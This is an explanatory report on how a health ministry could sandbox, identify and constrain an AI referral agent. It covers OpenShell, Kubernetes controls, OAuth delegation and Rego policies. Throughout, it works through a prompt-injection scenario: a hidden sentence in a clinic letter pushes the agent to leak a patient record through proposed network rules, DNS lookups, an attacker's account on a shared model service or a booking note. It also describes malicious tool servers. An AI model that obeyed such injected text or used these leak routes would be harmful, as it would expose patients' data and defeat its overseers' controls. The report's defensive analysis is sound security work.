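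The choice may instead depend on which sandboxes the cloud provider offers. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's Kubernetes service offers gVisor and Microsoft's offers Kata, while Amazon's had no managed sandbox in late 2026. Amazon's customers have to install and patch one themselves. A ministry on a smaller European cloud may well have to do the same.

### OpenShell, step by step

The referral agent can't be completely isolated, because it has to reach the patient database, the booking system and the model. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents, combines a sandbox with controlled access to outside systems. Geiger recommends using it with Red Hat's sandboxed containers, which rely on virtual machines, because each reduces the gaps the other leaves.

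An administrator starts with the gateway, the central service that stores policies and creates and deletes sandboxes. Teams that share the infrastructure can have separate workspaces and permissions. Everything else depends on the gateway, so access to it needs strict control. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* notes that since version 0.1.6 (27 October 2026), a gateway will not start unless the operator has configured authentication. Before that, an operator could presumably leave it open by mistake.

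The gateway then creates a sandbox for the referral. The agent runs there without administrator rights, under Landlock and seccomp. NVIDIA locks the file and process rules when the sandbox is created, so changing them requires a new sandbox. This fits Landlock, which doesn't let a running program loosen its own limits.

The supervisor checks every request that leaves the sandbox against the policy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, if the operator has configured rules for that kind of traffic. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys. The agent has only a placeholder, which the supervisor replaces with the real credential after the request passes its checks. A script that searched the sandbox for the booking system's password would find only the placeholder.

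Network rules, unlike file rules, can change while the agent runs. NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies* demonstrates this on version 0.1.2 with a coding agent that may connect only to a model on the same computer. When the user asks for a page from example.com, the connection fails and the log records a refusal. The administrator then adds a GitHub address to the rules, and the agent can fetch a file from there without a restart.

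The demonstration also shows two ways the rules can allow more access than intended. When an administrator edits a profile, a reusable set of rules, the change applies to every sandbox that uses it. If all the ministry's agents shared one profile, a destination added for a single referral would be open to all of them. The rules also list which programs may connect, but the list in the example includes Python, so any Python script the agent writes gets the same access.

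OpenShell can use any of several boundaries underneath. With Docker, a common program for running containers, the agent shares the host's kernel, as in the second row of the table above. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* recommends a small virtual machine for workloads that need a stronger boundary. So a contract that specifies only "OpenShell" doesn't determine how hard the sandbox is to escape.

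### Where the supervisor runs

Descriptions of OpenShell differ on where the supervisor runs because NVIDIA changed the design during 2026. In May, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor inside every sandbox that started the agent as a restricted child process. On Kubernetes, the supervisor ran by default in the agent's own container, which NVIDIA said needed elevated Linux privileges to set up the controls. An agent that escaped its restricted process would have been in this container, alongside the component that checked its requests.

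In the current design, the supervisor runs outside the sandbox, and NVIDIA now describes the two as separate boundaries. A small component in the sandbox starts the agent, identifies which program is making a request and passes this information on, but it never makes policy decisions. The sandbox can reach the network only through its channel to the supervisor, so an agent that takes over the whole sandbox still has to get its requests past a supervisor it does not control.

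The change probably came with release 0.1.0 in late September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, which covers the 28 September launch, describes a supervisor paired with each sandbox, and NVIDIA advertises "new isolation primitives" for the 0.1 series. Red Hat's preview in OpenShift AI 3.5 uses the older version 0.0.85, so its users probably still have the supervisor inside the sandbox. The ministry should ask a supplier for the version number, since both designs have the same product name.

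### What the policy prover can show

An agent may need a destination halfway through a task that nobody listed in advance. According to Red Hat, a refused request returns a message with the missing rule and an address for proposals. The agent can propose a narrow rule, and a person outside the sandbox accepts it or rejects it with a reason. Operators can also switch on automatic approval for low-risk changes. OpenShell then runs its policy prover, a program that uses formal logic to compare a policy's permissions with a limit.

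The prover either establishes that the permissions stay within the limit or gives a concrete action that would exceed it. This is stronger than testing, because a test tries only some requests and the proof covers every request that the prover's model can express. Red Hat lists four checks for automatic approval:

- whether the rule would reach internal addresses, such as those where clouds hand out a machine's own credentials;
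- whether it would open a connection that OpenShell can't inspect to a service for which the agent has credentials;
- whether a program could use credentials at a new destination;
- whether a program could use a new type of request, such as deletion, at a service where it already has credentials.

Three of the four checks concern credentials. Suppose the hidden sentence in the letter leads the agent to propose a rule allowing access to the attacker's own server, which accepts uploads without a login. According to Red Hat's description, that rule would pass all four checks, and only a separate warning from OpenShell would stop the automatic approval. The newer version lets the organisation set its own ceiling for the prover, which a ministry could presumably use to limit destinations. The ministry should leave automatic approval off until it has set that limit.

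NVIDIA tested part of this process in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Attacking agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and wrongly approved one, a malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the vendor and covers about nine hours of attacks on one target. A well-formed proposal with the same permissions might have been a harder test.

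### A Kubernetes design for agents

An organisation that already uses Kubernetes can assemble protection similar to OpenShell's from existing parts. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper sets out a plan for doing this for agents that maintain computer systems by reading logs and restarting programs, but much of it would suit the referral agent. In its threat model, an attacker fully controls the agent's choices, and every protection must still hold.

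| Layer | Main control |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | A separate, short-lived identity for each agent |
| 2. Authorisation and admission | Read-only rights by default, and checks on the content of every change |
| 3. Execution isolation | gVisor or Kata for any code the agent writes |
| 4. Network | No connections except to listed destinations |
| 5. Tool mediation | A gateway that checks each tool call and its details |
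| 6. Data and secrets | Credentials stay with the tools and never reach the agent |
| 7. Detection and response | Monitoring of system calls, and a kill switch |

Human approvals and spending limits apply across all seven layers.

The paper's sandbox configuration runs generated code under gVisor as an ordinary user, with all special Linux privileges removed and without a Kubernetes token. The code can't change the container's own files and has one scratch directory of 512 MiB, one processor core and 1 GiB of memory. A cryptographic fingerprint fixes the container image, so nobody can substitute another under the same name. A monitoring rule kills any process that tries to open the directory where a token would normally be.

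Kubernetes permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program run, but they can't stop it from setting the number to zero, which would shut the program down. An admission rule can, because it examines the content of a change before Kubernetes applies it. The paper's rules forbid agents to shut programs down this way, delete them, or modify the parts of the cluster that contain Kubernetes or the agents. If the check itself produces an error, Kubernetes refuses the change.

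However, the printed rule applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, and in the paper's design the agents have no direct route to Kubernetes. Tool servers in a different section make the changes with their own accounts, so the rule would not apply to them. This is probably an oversight, because the paper elsewhere describes admission rules for both kinds of account. An operator who copied the printed rule would lose one of the three safeguards in the paper's example of an attack through a log file.

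A trial run might have caught this, but the design is only a proposal. Podala Narasimha evaluates it with a table of threats and four imagined attacks, and reports no attack success rates, delays or costs. The experiments proposed for later include switching off the upper layers to see whether each lower one stops an attack by itself.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

If the ministry adopts the strict version of these controls, the script runs in a small virtual machine without credentials or a Kubernetes token, and the network rules allow only the destinations the referral needs. The hidden sentence tells the agent to send the patient's record to an address abroad. A script that tries to connect to that address fails, and one that exploits a kernel bug gains control of only its own virtual machine.

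The agent can still send data to the destinations on the list. The model's server has to be one of them, so the patient's file still goes there. Podala Narasimha lists this as a remaining risk and leaves it to contracts and rules on data location. The paper's sample network rule permits Amazon's model service in a US region, so a European ministry would have to change the rule. If the ministry runs the model itself, the file stays on its own machines, except for any parts that appear in logs it exports.

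A rule that permits a shared model service by name also doesn't distinguish the ministry's account from other customers' accounts. If the letter contains a key to the attacker's account at the same service, the agent could send the record there over a permitted connection. NVIDIA warns of a similar effect in the GitHub example, where permitting the host permits every repository on it. An attacker who can't get the agent to visit a strange website could put further instructions in a public repository. Some clouds let customers reach the model through a private address, or restrict where data can go even when the credentials are valid. The ministry should prefer a service that offers both.

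A less obvious way to leak the record is through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The paper's rule lets the agent connect to only a few names but look up any name. A lookup for a name the attacker owns reaches the attacker's own name server, so the agent could put pieces of the record into the names it looks up and never open a forbidden connection. The paper does not list this among its remaining risks. A simple fix is for the same rule to restrict lookups to the names it allows connections to.

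The free-text box in the referral form is the hardest case, because the network rules have to let the agent use it. The ministry can catch a record copied into the box only by checking the request's contents.

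## How are an agent's actions and model calls tied to an identity?

The sandbox's network rules determine which services the referral agent can reach, but not what it may do there. When the patient database receives a request for a patient's file, it has to verify which program sent the request and for which doctor, because any program on the ministry's network could put a doctor's name in a request.

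### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

Many organisations avoid the problem by giving all their agents one account. If the ministry did this, the account would need access to every patient's file, since any doctor might ask for a referral. Doctors could then use the agent to open files they aren't allowed to open directly. The database's log would record every agent request under the same account, without the doctor's name. If one copy of the agent misbehaved, the ministry could stop it only by disabling the account, which would stop the agent for everyone.

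According to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory proposal for a technical standard, an organisation's agents can end up sharing one credential. Staff create agents for each chat channel or project, but they usually have no authority to issue separate credentials for the services those agents will use.

The other shortcut is to let the agent use the doctor's own login. This is an improvement because the database applies that doctor's limits, but the agent can still do everything the doctor can, including prescribing drugs. The log records the doctor's name for every action, so nobody can tell whether the doctor or the agent opened a file. To cut off the agent, the ministry has to change the doctor's password, which also locks out the doctor.

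NIST, the American standards agency, warned against this practice in August 2026 in Fisher's *Back to the Future*. According to @IT's Japanese summary, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the practice leaves investigators unable to establish who performed an operation, which raises legal problems when the operation shares medical information.

Some older systems accept only a password, so an agent has to log in as the user. Unmitigated Risk's *Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads* admits to having no good answer for these systems, because their logs don't show whether the person or the agent acted. Newer systems can record the difference, but few organisations are ready to use them this way. Mogull's *Islands of Agents* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 18% of organisations were highly confident that their current identity systems could handle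 autonomous agents.

### An identity for the program

A workload identity belongs to a running program rather than a person. The best-known format is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which companies already use for ordinary cloud services. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, such as the health ministry, and a path within it, such as agents/referral. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every agent exactly one such identifier. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

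The identifier is only a name, so the agent also has to prove that the name is its own. When the referral agent starts, a provisioning service collects information about it, such as which software it runs and on which machine, and compares this with the ministry's rules. The information can include attestation, which is signed hardware evidence of which software the machine loaded. If everything matches, the service issues a certificate that links the identifier to a public key. The agent's side keeps the matching private key and signs messages with it, and any other program can check the signatures against the certificate.

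The certificate expires soon after it is issued, so an attacker who steals the private key can use it only briefly. Software renews the certificate automatically. Kasselman and colleagues advise against API keys, which are more common, because they usually last a long time, work for anyone who has a copy and don't identify the program using them.

If the agent connects directly to the database, each can check the other's certificate while they set up the encrypted connection. But large systems often place proxies in between, and a proxy ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the database receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. The agent can still identify itself to the database by signing each request, along with its destination and an expiry time, because the signature passes through the proxies unchanged.

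It is harder to give each agent its own identity when agents start other agents. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, Karthik Rampalli described helper agents that act with the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to the receiving service to come from the parent. If the referral agent started a helper to read blood results, a hijacked helper would have all the parent's access, and the log would not show which of the two had acted. Another participant asked how the agents could share a credential if using it required a private key. Requiring a key would prevent the problem, provided that each helper has its own and the parent doesn't share its key.

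### Tokens for a doctor and an agent

A workload identity shows that the referral agent sent a request, but not that a doctor asked it to. To show that a doctor did, Kasselman and colleagues rely on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a website, for example, access someone's calendar without learning their password.

In the ministry, the doctor logs in at an authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens, and approves the agent's request. The server sends the agent a one-time code. The agent returns the code, proves its own workload identity and receives an access token. The token is a signed record that names the doctor as its subject, the agent as the client and the database as the only valid recipient. It also contains a list of permissions and an expiry time. The database checks the signature and decides on the request based on both the doctor and the agent. It can log both names.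 The agent never handles the doctor's password.

The booking tool may then need to update the patient's record in a second service. Under OAuth's token exchange, the tool sends its token to the authorisation server and receives a new one, valid only for the second service and possibly with fewer permissions. The new token still has the doctor as its subject, and a separate field can record the agent as the actor. Forwarding the original token would give each new service a credential that it could leak or misuse.

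Even an exchanged token may be good for several requests, but a transaction token covers only one, with its details fixed. An attacker who found the transaction token for this patient's booking in an error log could not use it for another patient or a changed appointment.

The cardiologist's clinic is a separate organisation with its own authorisation server, which has no record of the ministry's doctors. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a standard for such cases, which the IETF's steering group approved in the summer of 2026. The ministry's server issues a short-lived signed grant intended for the clinic's server, which checks the grant and issues an access token for its own systems. The clinic therefore relies on the ministry's statement of who made the request and with what authority. A related draft would remove internal details from the grant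 before it is sent, which matters for a ministry because its tokens may contain staff names and the purpose of a medical request.

Many agents also ask the user to confirm a sensitive step, but a click in the agent's own window proves nothing to the service that receives the request. DeCock describes an early draft in which the service refuses the request and returns a signed description of the operation. The authorisation server shows this description to a person and, if the person agrees, issues a token for that operation alone, so the agent can't show the doctor one operation and carry out another. For the referral, this approval would make most sense before the patient's data leaves the ministry. If the doctor had to approve every file access, they would soon stop reading the requests, a risk that @IT also reports from the NIST post.

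### Key-bound tokens and credential brokers

Most access tokens work for whoever holds them. Token theft is a big enough problem that NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse. One defence is to tie the token to a key. The authorisation server includes a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token, and the database accepts the token only with a fresh signature from the matching private key. An attacker who copies the token from a log can't produce that signature.

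Requiring signatures doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent while it runs, because the agent can then sign on the attacker's behalf. Special hardware can stop the key from being copied, but the agent must still be able to use the key.

A credential broker keeps credentials from the agent entirely, as OpenShell's supervisor does by using placeholders. Kasselman and colleagues require at least that the language model have no access to credentials, since a prompt injection could make it reveal them.

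But an attacker who can direct the agent may not need the password. The hidden sentence in the clinic's letter can make the agent ask the broker for another patient's file, and if the broker's rules allow the request, the broker will add the credential. Bu (2026), commenting on the IETF draft, argues that a separate component still limits the damage when prompt injection has misled the agent's planning, because the component has a narrower job and enforces its own policy. This is right as long as the policy is narrow, since a broker that accepts any request to the patient database protects only the password.

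A broker can also bring back the shared account if it logs in to the booking system with one password for all agents, because the booking system's log will then show only that account. The ministry would have to keep a broker log of the doctor and agent behind each request, and match the two logs when something goes wrong. Matching logs is also the best it can do for old systems that accept only a doctor's password.

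### Ending an agent's access

The ministry can stop issuing tokens to an agent at any moment, but tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. Carleton's proposal has the same limit. If a signed statement of identity lasts five minutes and the access tokens obtained with it last an hour, an agent that the ministry retires just after it receives its statement could request a token at the last moment and keep its access for up to 65 minutes. Access tokens that last five minutes would reduce this to ten, but the authorisation server would have to issue many more of them and couldn't be down for long without stopping the agents.

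The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an OpenID Foundation standard, allows access to end before a token expires. When a system detects a problem, such as a cancelled session or a changed password, it signals the services that accept the agent's tokens, and they stop accepting them. Kasselman and colleagues require services to act on these signals without undue delay. A service that hasn't subscribed to the signals will keep accepting the token until it expires, so the ministry still needs short expiry times.

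### The intersection rule

Once the database can identify both the doctor and the agent, it has to combine their rights. The safe rule is to allow only what every relevant limit allows:

effective rights = U ∩ A ∩ T ∩ C

U is the set of things the user may do, A is the agent's ceiling (the most it may ever do for anyone), T is what the current task needs, and C is what current conditions permit. ∩ means intersection, the items in both sets.

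Suppose the ministry has a rule that once the agent has read a letter from outside, it may not send anything out of the ministry until the doctor confirms. The agent has just read the outside clinic's letter.

| Permission | Doctor (U) | Agent's ceiling (A) | Task (T) | Conditions (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the referred patient's file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Book that patient's cardiology appointment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
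| Send the referral letter to the cardiologist's clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read the file of the doctor's next patient | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Prescribe a drug for the referred patient | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the file of another doctor's patient | No | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

The doctor and the ceiling each have five of the six permissions, but the agent gets two. When the doctor confirms, the letter moves into C and the agent has three. The conditions can change during a task, so the database has to apply the rule to each request instead of once at the start.

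The two faulty set-ups each use only one of these sets. An agent with a borrowed login has all of U, so it can prescribe drugs. An agent with a shared account has all of A, so it can open the file of another doctor's patient. Under the intersection rule, a mistake in one set does less harm because the others still apply. If the ministry mistakenly included prescriptions in the ceiling, the task would still exclude them.

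When an agent acts on its own, for example in a nightly check for duplicate bookings, there is no user's set of permissions to limit it. Only the agent's ceiling and the task limit what it can do, so the ministry should give such an agent its own ceiling, much lower than the referral agent's.

T is the hardest set to write down. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to translate the task into a list of permissions, but their proposal doesn't specify how. If the model wrote the list after reading the letter, the sentence hidden in the letter could add permissions. For a routine referral, the ministry can fix the list in advance and fill in only the patient's number from the doctor's request.

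The database company Snowflake has built part of this rule into its product. In Snowflake's *Agent identity*, an administrator can set a "restricted session scope", a ceiling on privileges that applies when an agent is active in a user's session. The session then keeps only the user's privileges that fall within the ceiling. For instance, an administrator could make all agents read-only, or block the most powerful administrative roles while an agent is active. An application can also attach a ceiling to the token for a single task, which corresponds roughly to T. Separate rules can hide sensitive columns from agents even if the user may see them.

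Snowflake's general ceiling works only if the system recognises the session as an agent's. Snowflake automatically recognises its own agents and outside agents that connect through a properly marked login method. But if an agent borrows a user's login through a personal access token, Snowflake treats the session as the user's own and the ceiling doesn't apply. An organisation that relies on the ceiling therefore has to stop its staff from giving agents their personal tokens.

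For recognised agents, the logs contain most of the information missing from the faulty set-ups. One column records the type of agent that ran each query, and another lists the chain of agents involved in each data access, from the one that made the query to the one at the top.

### Binding a model call to an identity

A ministry could do all this for its database and still send the patient's file to the model with one API key that all its agents share. The model server would then receive the most sensitive data in the system with no record of the doctor or the task. Identity-bound inference closes this gap. The term isn't settled, and vendors may use it for something narrower, but here it means running a model request only for a verified agent and user, on a model and in a place that policy allows. Kasselman and colleagues support the first half of this definition, since the model in their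 framework is another service that checks the agent's identity and authority.

Suppose the ministry puts a gateway in front of its models. One turn of the referral agent's loop would then go as follows.

1. **Identity check.** The supervisor beside the sandbox presents the agent's certificate and proves that it has the private key. The gateway confirms that the caller is the referral agent.
2. **Token.** The supervisor adds a short-lived token from the authorisation server. It has the doctor as its subject, the agent as the actor and the gateway as the only valid recipient, along with the task's number.
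3. **Decision.** The gateway checks the token's signature and expiry time, then applies the intersection rule. This doctor may use AI for referrals, this agent may process patient files, and the task is still open.
4. **Model and region.** The gateway looks up which models may process patient files. The list has one open-weight model at two sites, the ministry's own server room and a second data centre in the same country. It picks the first.
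5. **Inference.** The gateway removes the agent's token, adds its own credential for the model server and forwards the text. The answer returns by the same route.
6. **Log entry.** The gateway records the doctor, agent, task, model version, site, time and decision. It stores a fingerprint of the token instead of the token itself, so nobody can use the log to impersonate the agent.

The agent never chooses the model or the site, so the hidden sentence can't get it to send the file to a model abroad, as long as the network rules block every other route to a model. Step 5 still depends on trust, because the gateway sends the file to an address that should belong to the ministry's server, but the identity check doesn't show which software is running there or whether an administrator can read the server's memory.

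### OpenShell's inference route

OpenShell has a built-in route for model calls that covers some of these steps. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, code in a sandbox sends its model requests to the local address inference.local. NVIDIA's "privacy router" intercepts each request, removes any credential the agent supplied and replaces the requested model with the one the administrator configured. It then adds the real credential and forwards the request. The router refuses types of request that the configured provider doesn't support.

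An agent on this route therefore can't choose its model or steal the key. NVIDIA's NemoClaw uses OpenShell for its model calls, and NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* confirms that the choice of provider and the credentials also stay outside the sandbox there.

The route does less to tie the call to a person. Each OpenShell gateway has one provider and one model for all its sandboxes. The router forwards only a short list of headers (labels sent with a web request), and none of the documented ones identifies the user. The model server therefore gets the same credential whether the request came from the referral agent or from an agent that orders office supplies, so it cannot apply different rules to the two or record which doctor was involved. The ministry would have to work out the agent and the doctor from OpenShell's own logs.

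OpenShell also has no region setting. The administrator sets the provider, the model and a time limit, so where the model runs depends on the provider's address and on how the provider handles requests sent there. Requests to inference.local can go to any supported provider, including OpenAI or Anthropic, even though the name suggests that the data stays on the machine. Ollama usually runs models locally, but NVIDIA notes that it also offers cloud-hosted models, which an administrator selects by adding ":cloud" to the model's name. Selecting one by mistake could send patient files to another company.

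Changes take effect in running sandboxes within about five seconds, which is useful if the ministry has to drop a provider quickly. But an administrator who switches a shared gateway to a foreign provider diverts the model calls of every agent that uses it at once.

The ministry could run a separate OpenShell gateway for the agents that handle patient data. The gateway's only provider would be the ministry's own model gateway, and few people would be allowed to change that setting. The network rules would have to block other model services, because OpenShell checks direct calls to those services only against the network rules. To tie each model call to a doctor, the ministry would still have to add a component that passes the doctor's token to its model gateway.

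### When the call or its log goes abroad

A call that is correctly tied to an identity can still be processed in the wrong country. Suppose the model server in the capital is overloaded, and a load balancer behind the ministry's gateway redirects the request to a data centre abroad, the kind of failover that TechTarget warns about. No identity check fails, because the doctor and the agent haven't changed and the token is still valid. The gateway may log the domestic site as the destination, because it selected that site in step 4.

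To prevent this, the gateway has to choose the site again for every retry, and nothing behind it may choose a different one. The ministry can also give the gateway only credentials that don't work outside the permitted sites. A redirected request would then fail, but the foreign server might still receive the text before rejecting the credential, so the network should block the connection too. With these restrictions, the doctor has to wait if both domestic sites are busy, which is probably acceptable for a referral.

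The patient's file can also go abroad through the log, if the log contains the full text of each model call and a foreign company hosts the monitoring service. OpenShell's sandboxes send their logs to the gateway, so the gateway's location also matters here. The ministry could keep the full text in its own storage and send the monitoring service only the time, the result and an error code. Even this reduced record would probably count as customer data under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act.

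In an interview with TechTarget, Cathal McCarthy of the software company Kore.ai listed five points of control: the data, the inference, the model weights, the encryption keys and the operation of the identity layer. A ministry that rents its authorisation server from an American company depends on that company for every token. A foreign order could shut down the server and stop all the ministry's agents, even if the models run in the capital. A dishonest operator could also issue valid tokens in any doctor's name. The ministry should therefore run the authorisation server itself or choose a domestic operator, and keep the signing keys under its own control.

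### Workload or person?

Experts disagree about whether agents should have the kind of identity that programs have or the kind that people have. Kasselman and colleagues treat agents as workloads, since an agent is a program that calls a model and some tools in a loop. In their view, existing standards cover most of what agents need. Lombardo, one of the group, argues in *Assembly Required* that the parts exist but few people have put them together. With this approach, the ministry can use tested software and doesn't have to wait for a new protocol.

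Unmitigated Risk argues that agents have more in common with people than with ordinary workloads. Workload identity suits a closed system in which an administrator knows every program and connection beforehand. An agent with an open-ended job is more like a consultant who may discover halfway through that the answer is in a department nobody mentioned. It needs delegated authority, limits, a time frame and someone to ask before exceeding those limits, and identity systems for people already have these concepts. The essay still accepts workload identity and regards attestation as the foundation, because it makes no sense to delegate authority to software that someone may have tampered with.

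The two sides partly agree. Kasselman and colleagues also use OAuth for delegation, and Unmitigated Risk accepts that workload identity fits agents with short, well-defined tasks. They mainly disagree about whether anyone can list an agent's permissions before it starts work. The ministry can do this for the referral agent, so a workload identity with a doctor's delegated authority should be enough. If the ministry asked an agent to find out why waiting times were rising, it couldn't list the necessary files in advance, and the objection to workload identity would be stronger.

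Mogull takes a middle position and recommends a different pattern for each kind of agent. An assistant on someone's laptop acts more or less as that person. An agent inside a commercial online service uses the provider's identity system, over which the customer has little control. An agent that an organisation runs on its own infrastructure can act for a user or under its own identity. The referral agent acts for a user on infrastructure that the ministry controls, which is the easiest case to get right.

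Others think both camps neglect the human responsible for the agent. Beyer (2026) argues in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* that present systems authenticate software without a lasting link to the person who authorised it, and that anyone can copy an agent without leaving a trace of the copy's origin. OAuth tokens that name both a user and an agent partly address the first problem, but only while they pass between systems that preserve both names.

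### Standards work at the IETF and NIST

In September 2026, WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The group will now develop the text, which is not yet an approved standard. At the July meeting most speakers supported the draft, but one said it mixed up definitions, and another asked for agents to be separated from workloads. Several specifications it builds on were unfinished. The group hoped to complete the format for workload credentials by its November meeting in San Francisco.

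The IETF's OAuth group has more proposals than it can handle. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months and argued that the subject and actor fields in today's tokens are too simple to represent delegation to agents. Dick Hardt doubted that OAuth has the right foundation and has written a new protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments in June. The ministry can start with OAuth, which its existing software probably supports, but the details of delegation are likely to change.

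Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February 2026, drew more than 600 responses. NIST followed in October with ten design principles, published in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Under these principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes rise, and the agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

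NIST plans demonstrations and a practical guide. Its identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, told a conference that more of the experts who responded wanted to adapt existing standards than to start afresh (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). A European ministry doesn't have to follow an American agency's guide, but it could be a useful checklist for a tender because the underlying protocols are open and work with software from any country.

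### A valid identity and a wrong purpose

Identity checks can establish which agent made a request, for whom and with what authority, but not whether the request serves the doctor's purpose. At the same conference, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov gave the example of an agent that has authenticated with a valid passkey, although nobody has verified its specific intent.

Such a case arises if the hidden sentence causes the agent to copy the patient's record into the referral form's free-text box. The agent has a valid certificate, the doctor has approved the task, the token is tied to the right key, and the booking system is a permitted recipient. The doctor may read the file, and the task requires reading it. All the checks pass because the agent is the referral agent and is acting for that doctor.

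Unmitigated Risk attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between delegation and agents. When a person asks a colleague to handle their calendar, both understand roughly what that includes. An agent has only the instructions and may follow them in a way the user would have stopped. Comparing each request with the user's goal would probably require another language model, which can make the same kind of mistake and would slow down every request.

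The purpose can also be wrong from the start. A curious doctor could ask the agent to summarise a neighbour's file. If the neighbour is a patient at the same practice, the doctor may well have the right to open the file, and the agent would obey. Identity at least helps afterwards, because the log records the doctor and the task, and an auditor can ask why there was a referral request but no referral. In the letter case, the log would show a normal booking with the correct names, and an auditor would find the leak only by reading what the agent wrote in the box.

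## How does a policy decide which actions go through?

A hijacked referral agent passes identity checks, so whether it can copy a patient's record into the booking form depends on the policy and which parts of a request the policy covers.

### Four inputs and three answers

A policy decision is a function of four things: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource that the action affects, and the context, which is anything else that matters, such as what the agent has already read. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service with the same four inputs. For an agent, the function needs three possible results:

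decide(principal, action, resource, context) = allow, deny or ask

"Ask" means that the enforcement point holds the request until a person approves or refuses it. The language model takes no part in the decision, so the hidden sentence in the clinic's letter may change what the agent requests, but it can't change the function's answer to a given request.

Two languages for writing such policies are Cedar, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, and Rego, used by the open-source Open Policy Agent. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS's agent platform denies a request unless some policy permits it, and one matching "forbid" policy overrides any number of permits. AWS has proved by automated reasoning that Cedar's decision program always behaves this way and that the order of the policies does not affect the decision. The proof does not cover the policies that people write for the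 program.

Cedar returns only allow or deny. To get an "ask" result, the ministry could evaluate each request twice, with and without the doctor's confirmation in the context, and consult the doctor when only the confirmed version passes. Rego can return any value, so it is better for a short example.

### A policy for the referral agent

```rego
package ministry.referral

import rego.v1

default decision := "deny"

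same_task if {
    input.principal.agent == "referral"
    input.principal.doctor == input.context.task.doctor
    input.resource.patient == input.context.task.patient
}

decision := "allow" if {
    same_task
    input.action in {"read_file", "book_appointment"}
}

decision := "ask" if {
    same_task
    input.action == "send_letter"
    input.resource.recipient == "cardiology-clinic"
}
```

The `default` line makes the policy deny by default. According to Styra, a company that publishes guides to Rego, a rule without a default has no value when its conditions fail. The program at the enforcement point would then have to handle a missing answer, and a careless programmer might treat it as permission.

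The `same_task` rule compares each request with the record the ministry made when the doctor submitted the task. The agent must not be able to write to that record, or the letter could lead the agent to change it. The policy doesn't check whether the doctor may open this patient's file, because the database already does that.

| Request | Action | Details | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | `book_appointment` | The doctor's patient, with a two-line note for the cardiologist | allow |
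| Injected | `send_letter` | The same patient's record, to an address abroad | deny |
| Allowed but harmful | `book_appointment` | The same patient, with the whole record in the note | allow |

The policy blocks the injected request because no rule includes that recipient, but it allows the harmful booking because the booking rule doesn't check the note. The ministry could add a condition limiting notes to 300 characters. That would keep out the full record but not an HIV diagnosis, and it would prevent the agent from sending the cardiologist a longer note when the case called for one.

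### AgentBound: permissions for tool servers

The agent's tools are programs too, and some may be malicious. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, often runs on the same computer as the agent with all the agent's rights. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies a separate policy to each server.

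The policy starts from a manifest, a list of the kinds of access a server needs, modelled on Android app permissions. The ministry's booking server would list outgoing network connections and little else. When the server first runs, the user fills in the details, such as the address of the booking system. AgentBound then starts the server in a container with only those rights, without changes to the server's code. The prototype controls access to files, environment variables and network connections. A manifest can also list the camera, microphone and clipboard, but the prototype does not yet control access to them.

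The AgentBound evaluation used 14 malicious servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped eight of them and some of the attacks by a ninth. One of the eight posed as a Google Maps tool but sent its requests to a different address. The other five servers got through. One was a clock whose description included instructions to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that the model made with another tool. The clock stayed within its permissions, and the other tool was allowed to make transfers, so no rule blocked the attack. The record in the booking note gets through for much the same reason.

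Starting a server in the container took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer than starting it directly. After that, an operation such as reading a file took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. These delays are small compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for its model.

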